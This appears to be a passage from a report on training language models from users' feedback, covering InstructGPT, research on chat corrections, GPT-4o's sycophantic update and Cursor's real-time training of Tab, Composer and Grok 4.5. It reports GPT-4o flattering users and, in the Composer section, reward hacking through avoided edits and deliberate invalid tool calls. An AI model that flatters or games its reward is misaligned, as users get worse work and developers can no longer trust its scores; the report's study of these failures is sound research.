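A chat usually leaves only a request, an answer and perhaps the user's next message, which may be a correction, thanks or an unrelated question. A run in an agent scaffold, by contrast, often ends in a result that a program can check, such as a passing test. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI was already training on what people typed into its models, but it used only their requests and paid other people to judge the answers.

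### InstructGPT: users' requests and paid judgement

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In January 2022 it became the default model for customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the training prompts came from people trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it could train on their prompts. OpenAI left out requests from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. It also removed personal information and took at most 200 prompts from each user.

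About 40 paid contractors wrote the remaining prompts and did all the human judging. The table shows the number of training prompts at each stage.

| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from users | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer to each prompt |
| Training a reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers per prompt |
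| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing further |

A reward model is a network that gives any answer a score. OpenAI trained it on every pair of answers in a contractor's ranking, minimising

$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the reward model in effect predicts the contractor's choice with a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With a three-point lead, the probability is 95% and the loss is 0.05. In the last stage, InstructGPT answered users' prompts and the reward model scored the answers, so the contractors' preferences could shape its replies to thousands of requests they had never ranked.

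The users never rated anything. The contractors had to infer from each prompt what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have guessed wrong.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. To see whether academic datasets would work as well, OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of language tasks, one of them an early version of Google's Flan. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to what users ask for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of users' prompts, while classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets because they are easy to score, made up about 18%.

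The comparison does not isolate the value of the users' prompts, because the academic models were also trained without the rankings and the reinforcement learning. The model that had completed only the first stage, where contractors wrote almost nine in ten of the prompts, provides better evidence. It beat both academic models in more than 70% of comparisons. OpenAI could therefore have achieved much of the improvement by paying people to write prompts. It had to start that way, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions.

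### Rewriting answers with the user's help

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so most public research on learning from chats relies on a few collections. WildChat's conversations come from people who received free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their logs, whereas ShareGPT's are ones that users chose to post. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages by type. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% tried again with some feedback, for example by asking for more detail, while 5% repeated the request without feedback and 1% expressed satisfaction.

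By this count, just over a third of follow-up messages contain feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found far more in 34 WildChat conversations labelled by hand, where 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. The samples and definitions differ, but automatic labelling may also explain part of the gap. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the feedback marked by hand.

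Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe two versions of an approach they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. In the first, the model uses the user's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, for example by adding figures the user asked for. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second version also works for requests that had no follow-up. A model uses the user's past conversations to write a short description of their preferences, such as a liking for statistics and concrete evidence. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, and an existing reward model scores them using that description. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a training pair.

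They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared each with one that ignored what was known about the user. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of instructions, and a stronger model compares each answer with a reference model's. In the user test, OpenAI's o3 judged whether an answer suited a particular WildChat user better than ChatGPT's original reply did. All scores are percentages of comparisons won, or close equivalents.

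| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | User test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| New answers, written without the feedback | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Answers rewritten using the feedback | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the user's history | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the user's history | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

On the two general tests, the feedback and the histories added about one point at most. Nearly all of the improvement came from practising on users' requests and using a reward model to choose between answers. In the user test, however, feedback added almost six points and histories more than three. Ten people compared answers on real conversations and preferred the trained models to the original about 73% of the time.

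The rewrites improved results on the user test by 23.4 points when the reward model filtered out poor ones, but by only 2.5 points without that filter. Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

The experiment may have understated the value of feedback. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama. As a result, some complaints in the training data were about mistakes that ChatGPT had made but Llama had not.

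### Learning from the next message directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use a follow-up message without writing a new answer or consulting a reward model. It is a relative of context distillation, with the user's next message as the helpful context. The model processes the logged answer twice, once as usual and once with that message added to the prompt as a hint. In GRPO, all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, but here each token gets its own:

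$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, $o$ is the user's next message, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns. Training reinforces a token if the hint makes it more probable, which gives it a positive advantage, and discourages it if the hint makes it less probable.

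In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the objection | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | ln(0.03/0.60) = −3.00 |
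| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Almost all of the correction applies to the comma, where the model should have stopped. The probabilities of the later words barely change, because once the comma is there, the model predicts that a sentence will follow, with or without the objection in its context. As training makes the comma less likely after YES, the alternatives become more likely, including ending the reply there. The user doesn't have to supply a correct answer or a score.

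If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an email to a colleague and then for the product of 27 and 4. If the user instead asks for a more formal version of the email, the method makes the model less likely to use words like "Hey" and "Quick".

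For the main experiment they used WildFeedback, a subset of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 yielded around 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the next message. They trained four models on this data, and the table shows the models' scores before and after training. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit constraints, such as a word limit. The hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding, and the creative writing prompts both come from a newer version of Arena-Hard. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects.

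| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

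Most of the changes are small. The smallest model gained the most on AlpacaEval, more than eight points, but its score on the hard prompts fell. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that smaller models less reliably work out what a follow-up message implies about an earlier answer. The choice of conversations also made some difference. Trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

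GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so each model was learning from complaints about another model's work. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written many of the answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. A company that trains on its own chatbot's recent conversations would have data much closer to on-policy, which might produce larger gains than these experiments did.

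The method can also adapt a model to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preferences reversed, the model's behaviour did too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method would also let people steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, since it cannot distinguish legitimate corrections from malicious ones.

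### Corrections that apply to one person

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of a user's feedback could make a model worse. They took conversations in which the user was dissatisfied and used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers, either from the original request alone or from both the request and the feedback. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 such answers.

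With WildChat data, training on answers that took account of the feedback gave better results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Mistral-7B scored 6.32 out of 10, against 5.77 after training on answers written from the request alone. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex, it scored 31.8 with the feedback, 51.7 without it, and 56.2 after training on new answers to randomly chosen conversations. The other model, Vicuna-7B, scored lower on WildBench after training on the answers that used feedback than it had before training.

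Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught the models to guess what users wanted but had not said. Guessing could help when a question is vague but hurt when the request already states what the user wants. A later paper gives an example of how a model might learn to guess this way. A user asks for a pasta recipe, receives one, and then says that it should be vegan. If a developer trains a model to answer the original request with a vegan recipe, the model learns to assume that people who ask for a pasta recipe want a vegan one, which is wrong for most of them.

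*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) is a reply to Liu's paper. The researchers had a model decide which pieces of feedback in real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only about 48% did. For those, they asked two models to improve the criticised answers, with and without the feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with the feedback and 26% without it.

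They argue that earlier studies missed this benefit because of how those studies compared answers. When only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger model that judged the answers without seeing the feedback preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time if Gemini had written it and 54% if Qwen had. Models seem to be poor at recognising corrections they would not have made themselves. In a separate test on answers with planted errors, Gemini was a less accurate judge on the questions where it had needed feedback to fix its own answer.

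The reply weakens part of Liu's case. Liu and colleagues also used a scoring model to compare the two kinds of new answer, and the answers that used feedback won 19% of the time when the scoring model could not see the feedback and 48% when it could. But the fall on WildBench is harder to dismiss, because there the trained models answered new questions on which nobody had given feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared individual answers and did not train a model on them. Their measure of success on real conversations was also shaky. It scored answers on whether they addressed the feedback, which favours a model that has read the feedback, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

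A developer who rewarded whatever users praised would sometimes reinforce a model for going along with improper requests. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, some users praised a model for complying with an improper request, and in one collection many of these users were trying to get round the model's safety training.

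### Thanks for a failed attempt

A user's reaction is also a poor guide when the user is being polite or cannot tell whether the work succeeded. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year, with other programs playing the users.

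In the first set of tasks, the model shopped in a simulated online store. When Kongsilp let it train only on attempts that had truly succeeded, its score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. A second model then chose the attempts by reading the users' reactions. In three of five runs, it mistook between one and three polite goodbyes for success on the first night. One shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The scores in all three runs fell almost to zero by the next day and never recovered.

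Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. With this reader, four of five lives stayed close to the ideal for two weeks. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. Because users rarely gave clear approval, each life trained on only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

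The second set of tasks was customer service, where success depended on changes to a database that the customer could not see. The reader interpreted the customers' words correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures, because the customers had sincerely thanked the model for bookings and refunds it had got wrong. Interpreting people's reactions more accurately would not solve this. A user of the charity's medical assistant who has not read the trial would likewise thank it for the summary with the six-week error.

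Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, the share of failures among the training examples had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp points out that this figure exaggerates the effect, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night is a fairer test, since all the lives started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on a reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less.

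A commercial model is unlikely to collapse after one bad example, because each example is a tiny part of its training. In the shop, the small model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, which is an easy skill to gain or lose. The more general finding is that errors in reading feedback do not average out when they are all in the same direction. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do, such as returning a product or repeating a request, because people have little reason to be polite in their actions. Code editors already record whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggestion.

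### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had been trained too heavily on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, released on 25 April, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

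ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a GPT‑4o update added these ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI considered the ratings useful on the whole, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but the changes in the update weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The update also adjusted the model's default personality, so the ratings were probably not the only cause of its sycophancy.

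User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. As the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off, and OpenAI's other evaluations had not looked for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users who tried the new version in a comparison test liked it. A test that relied on users' immediate reactions was unlikely to expose a fault that came from training on those reactions. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

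The flattery is evidence that ratings from ordinary use can change a leading model's behaviour even for people who have never rated an answer. It also shows how little a thumbs-up can tell you, since the user may have liked the answer because it was correct, well written or agreeable. A written correction often identifies the fault.

### Style, instructions and knowledge

Training on conversations most clearly improves the tone and format of a model's responses and how closely it follows requests. In Kleine Buening's experiment, all four models improved on AlpacaEval and IFEval, but their MMLU-Pro scores moved by less than a point, and their results on hard maths and coding prompts ranged from 1.2 points worse to 1.5 points better. Scores on three further tests of knowledge and common sense, run only on Qwen3-8B, barely changed.

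Jin and colleagues report a gain in reasoning, with their model's average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. They did not use WildChat for this experiment because no public collection of real conversations about hard reasoning problems was available. Instead, they took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems in which paid annotators had already marked the wrong steps. A simulated user pointed out the faulty step, and the model revised its solution. Scores also rose on science questions, which suggests that feedback locating an error can teach a fairly general skill. However, Jin and colleagues do not report how much the model would have improved from the same practice without the feedback. Few chatbot users check a proof line by line, so such feedback is probably rare in real conversations.

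OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, which limited how much it could add. OpenAI's view resembles the later argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing reasoning more reliable.

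Learning what users want can weaken some of a model's other abilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed some of the original pretraining text into the training. Kongsilp saw a similar loss in the customer service experiment. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained only on real successes, improved at airline bookings, which supplied most of those successes. Its score on telephone support, which the training did not include, fell from 32% to 10%.

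Still, a model that follows instructions better is more useful in almost any job. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 could do some of the same tasks, but only with more careful prompting. A builder who wants to avoid speeding up general AI therefore has a reason to take chat data seriously, even if it teaches a model few new facts.

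A builder who withholds users' ratings and corrections but shares their prompts for training may be sharing the more useful data. InstructGPT's users contributed only their requests, and in Jin's experiment the requests, together with a reward model, accounted for nearly all of the improvement on general tests. A model developer could often replace these prompts by paying people to write requests or by using a public collection like WildChat. The hardest prompts to replace are probably those from specialists describing real problems in their own work, and a tool for complex work attracts such prompts.

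## Cursor: from autocomplete feedback to a general-purpose model

Programmers judge AI-written code as they work, by accepting a suggestion or typing over it, and by keeping an edit or undoing it. Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, used those reactions to train an autocomplete model in 2025 and a coding agent in early 2026. By July 2026, Cursor's data had also been used to train Grok 4.5, a general-purpose model that other companies can build on.

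### Tab: when to make a suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, and even a perfect model often can't predict what someone will type next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

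Their example reward gives the model 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. In general, if the reward is $a$ for acceptance and $-b$ for rejection, the threshold is $b/(a+b)$. Cursor can make Tab more or less cautious by changing $a$ and $b$, and the model never has to output a probability. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the option to jump to another place in the code.

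Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, the family of RL algorithms that includes GRPO. These methods change the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the programmer's code, $a$ is what Tab does (a particular suggestion or none), $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of $a$ in state $s$ under the current model. Training makes actions with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

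The average, $\mathbb{E}$, has to cover the current model's actions. Suppose an old version of Tab kept adding comments nobody wanted, and the new version has almost stopped. The old logs contain many rejected comments but little about the new version's mistakes. After every update, Cursor therefore sends the new version to its users and collects fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues write that most other developers instead train on fixed datasets or paid judgements and release a new model every few months.

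The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and they would accept about 38% of those, which is again 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The training seems to have improved Tab's ability to choose when to make a suggestion more than its ability to write code.

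GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, had used a filter to reduce unwanted suggestions. As Jackson and colleagues recount, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot passed 11 facts about the situation to a small separate model, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If that model's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. A filter leaves the weights of the code-writing model unchanged, so it suits a builder who wants feedback to improve only the tool. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself, because Tab had already learned a great deal about code that a filter would lack.

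Tab is a specialised model, so better timing of its suggestions adds little to general AI. But other developers could copy the method once Cursor had described it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to do something similar with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The modified software reports an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or ten seconds pass. Anyone can reproduce this, but they need their own users to accept or reject the suggestions.

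### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs, such as finding a bug, editing several files and running the tests. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer quite faithfully, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor avoids this problem by training the model on its interactions with real users.

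1. Programmers work with the current checkpoint, a saved version of Composer's weights. Suppose one of them asks it to fix a date that appears wrongly on an invoice. Composer edits two files. The programmer keeps one edit, undoes the other and writes that the time zone is still wrong. The editor records these reactions.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of such interactions and converts the reactions into rewards.
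3. The training program calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, since people undo good edits and keep bad ones, and training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users complained that an earlier version explained too much, further training on those complaints after the fault was fixed could make the model explain too little.

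Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. The tests ran in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the starting rates. If users previously sent a dissatisfied message after 10% of replies, and the change is relative, they would now send one after 9.7%. The measures are also close to what the training rewards. If a model attempted only easy edits, a larger share of its edits would survive, even if it were no better at programming.

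Cursor describes two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing the job better. In one, Composer learned to avoid difficult edits. In the other, it learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every training example that contained an invalid call, so these failures went unpenalized. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

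The avoidance of edits was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a reply without edits could not lose points for bad code. Composer began to answer risky requests with clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is vague, but the reward never discouraged asking another one, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that share, and it changed the reward until the share was stable.

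Tab's example reward also gives a higher score for showing nothing than for showing a suggestion that is unlikely to be accepted. Cursor wants this behavior from an autocomplete, but a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed. With the same scoring, the agent learns to avoid the tasks where it is least likely to succeed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater danger with real users but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is a fair point about broken commands and needless questions, but it is weaker for faults that users overlook. Kongsilp found that simulated customers thanked a model for bookings it had got wrong. A programmer may keep an edit with a security hole for months, but Composer usually receives its feedback within an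 hour.

Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will be judging a finished result. It is also looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Most of the benefit of training a model on one organisation's habits would stay inside that organisation, which a cautious builder might prefer to one model for everybody.

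Cursor built Composer 2, the next version, from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, the model that Moonshot had trained to direct sub-agents, instead of pretraining its own. The improvements from Cursor's users stayed in Cursor's copy of the weights. The approach produced a competitive specialist model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench, compared with 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest reasoning settings. An average task cost $0.44 with Composer in its fast mode and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own coding tool. Composer had an advantage on this benchmark because Cursor wrote the tests and had trained the model in its own scaffold.

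### Grok 4.5: from a specialist to a general-purpose model

On 8 July 2026 Cursor released Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's company SpaceX and the successor to xAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it "the first we've built for more than software engineering" and lists data science, finance and legal work among its uses. SpaceXAI also sells access through its own developer console, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so tools unrelated to Cursor can also use the model.

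The training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which record how people work with codebases and software tools. Cursor wanted the model to learn both from existing software and from exchanges between programmers and agents. One cycle of Composer's real-time RL uses billions of tokens, so the data for Grok was perhaps a thousand times as large.

At least some of this data entered training at an earlier stage than Composer's feedback did. In a post that AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026) dates to 25 May, Musk announced that the model underlying Grok 4.5 had finished training and that developers had added "a lot of Cursor data" in "supplementary training". Fine-tuning was then under way, and RL was due to start a few days later. The supplementary stage therefore seems to resemble the mid-training of Olmo-3-7B, whose developers added synthetic reasoning late in pretraining.

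If so, Grok learned from these records mainly by predicting the next token, which does not require user approval as a reward. A record of a programming session contains a request, the files an agent opened, the error message that followed and the change that fixed the error. A model trained to predict such text learns how this kind of work usually proceeds. It also learns the agents' bad habits unless the developers remove failed sessions or mark them as failures. Composer's real-time RL needs reactions to Composer itself, but this kind of training can use sessions from any period and any model.

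Cursor and SpaceXAI then applied RL to difficult problems in programming and other office work. Many existing problems had become too easy to teach the model anything, so engineers specified new ones and how to check their solutions. Large groups of AI agents then built and refined the environments. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and describes this work as one way it used its previous model to speed up development of the next. A coding agent can thus help develop its successor even if nobody trains on its users' data.

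For the rest of the training data, Cursor used a broader mix than it had for Composer 2.5, adding science and engineering tasks, research papers and other professional work. It also included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase by mistake, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that benchmark out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for later models. If Cursor could overlook its own code in a collection this large, it could at least as easily miss a customer's confidential file.

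### Whose data Cursor could use

A setting called Privacy Mode lets Cursor's users choose whether the company trains on their data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as of June 2026, Cursor does not train on users' data when the setting is on, and its agreements with model providers forbid them to store or train on it. Providers may still keep material for investigation if it triggers an abuse detector. When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions and use them "to improve our AI features and train our models".

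According to Cursor's security page, as quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, every request to the company's servers carries a marker showing whether the user has Privacy Mode on, and more than half of users do. If Cursor followed its policy, the data for Grok 4.5 came from the minority of users who had it off. Their share of the code could be larger or smaller than their share of the accounts.

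It is unclear from the policy whether those users had agreed to help train Grok. In its Slack app directory listing as of February 2026, Cursor promised that even with Privacy Mode off, it would use the data to improve its product "but never for third-party training". SpaceXAI was still a separate company when Grok 4.5 came out, because SpaceX did not own Cursor until August. Cursor could argue that Grok 4.5 was one of "our models" because Cursor had helped build it. But a user who read either statement in February would probably not have expected their work to be used to train a model released under another company's name.

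onyxdigital (2026), in *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*, examined SpaceX's financial filings and found nothing about what the trillions of tokens contain. They could be public code, records of editing, prompts, accepted and rejected suggestions, customers' private code or some combination. onyxdigital also found no statement about whether the data included that of paying business customers. The post is careful not to allege that Cursor used private code.

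Cursor changed its policy on 15 July, a week after the release of Grok 4.5. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, the old version allowed Cursor to share prompts and limited usage data with a model's supplier when a user chose that model with Privacy Mode off. A footnote exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025. The new version drops both the permission and the exemption, and it adds SpaceXAI to the companies whose retention rules users should read. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor and judged that it probably made no practical difference. A version that ConductAtlas captured in September, after the company was sold, still allowed Cursor to train only on data from users with Privacy Mode off.

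### How much Cursor's data improved Grok

No published comparison isolates the contribution of Cursor's data. handyai's *Model Drop* gives Grok 4.5 a score of 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was 16 points above the previous Grok, but the two models differ in much more than Cursor's data. razomua.media's *Grok 4.5 Released with Acknowledged Benchmark Contamination* reports that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its predecessor. It was also trained with the broader mix of documents and the new RL environments. Any of these could account for a large part of the gain.

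Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, a product page, claims that the model solves multi-step tasks in fewer than half the steps comparable models take. Records of experienced programmers at work might well teach a model to use fewer steps, but so might RL on long tasks. To tell which was responsible, the companies would have to train the same model twice from the same checkpoint, once with Cursor's data and once with an equal amount of other code, and give both versions the same RL. They could do this with a small model for much less money.

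Both versions would also need tests in subjects other than programming. The joint training has continued, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* includes results from several professions. The table gives some of them in per cent, alongside those of two competing models.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
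| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0 | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 48.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 is a general-purpose model, and in legal work it did far better than two competitors that beat it in clinical reasoning. But it has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and was trained with RL for longer, so we can't conclude from these scores that programmers' sessions made it better at law. The developers did train Grok 4.7 to work in the scaffold of Grok Bot, SpaceX's general-purpose agent, and Cursor credits this training with better results in conversation and office work.

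Some of what Grok learned from Cursor's users plausibly carries over to other jobs. Looking for the cause of a fault, checking a fix and starting again after a failure are useful in most professions, and few public documents record people doing these things step by step. Knowledge of a specific programming library is much less likely to help with work on a contract.

Even with Cursor's data, Grok 4.5 trailed the best models. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, handyai reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62% in its developers' own test but 53% in a neutral one, where Fable 5 scored 70%. Anthropic and OpenAI had reached higher scores without a partnership of this kind, although both have their own coding tools. Cursor's data may have mattered most by helping a lagging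 developer catch up. That can still speed up AI development, because it adds a strong competitor and lowers prices. SpaceXAI charged $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, while Opus 4.8 cost $25.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

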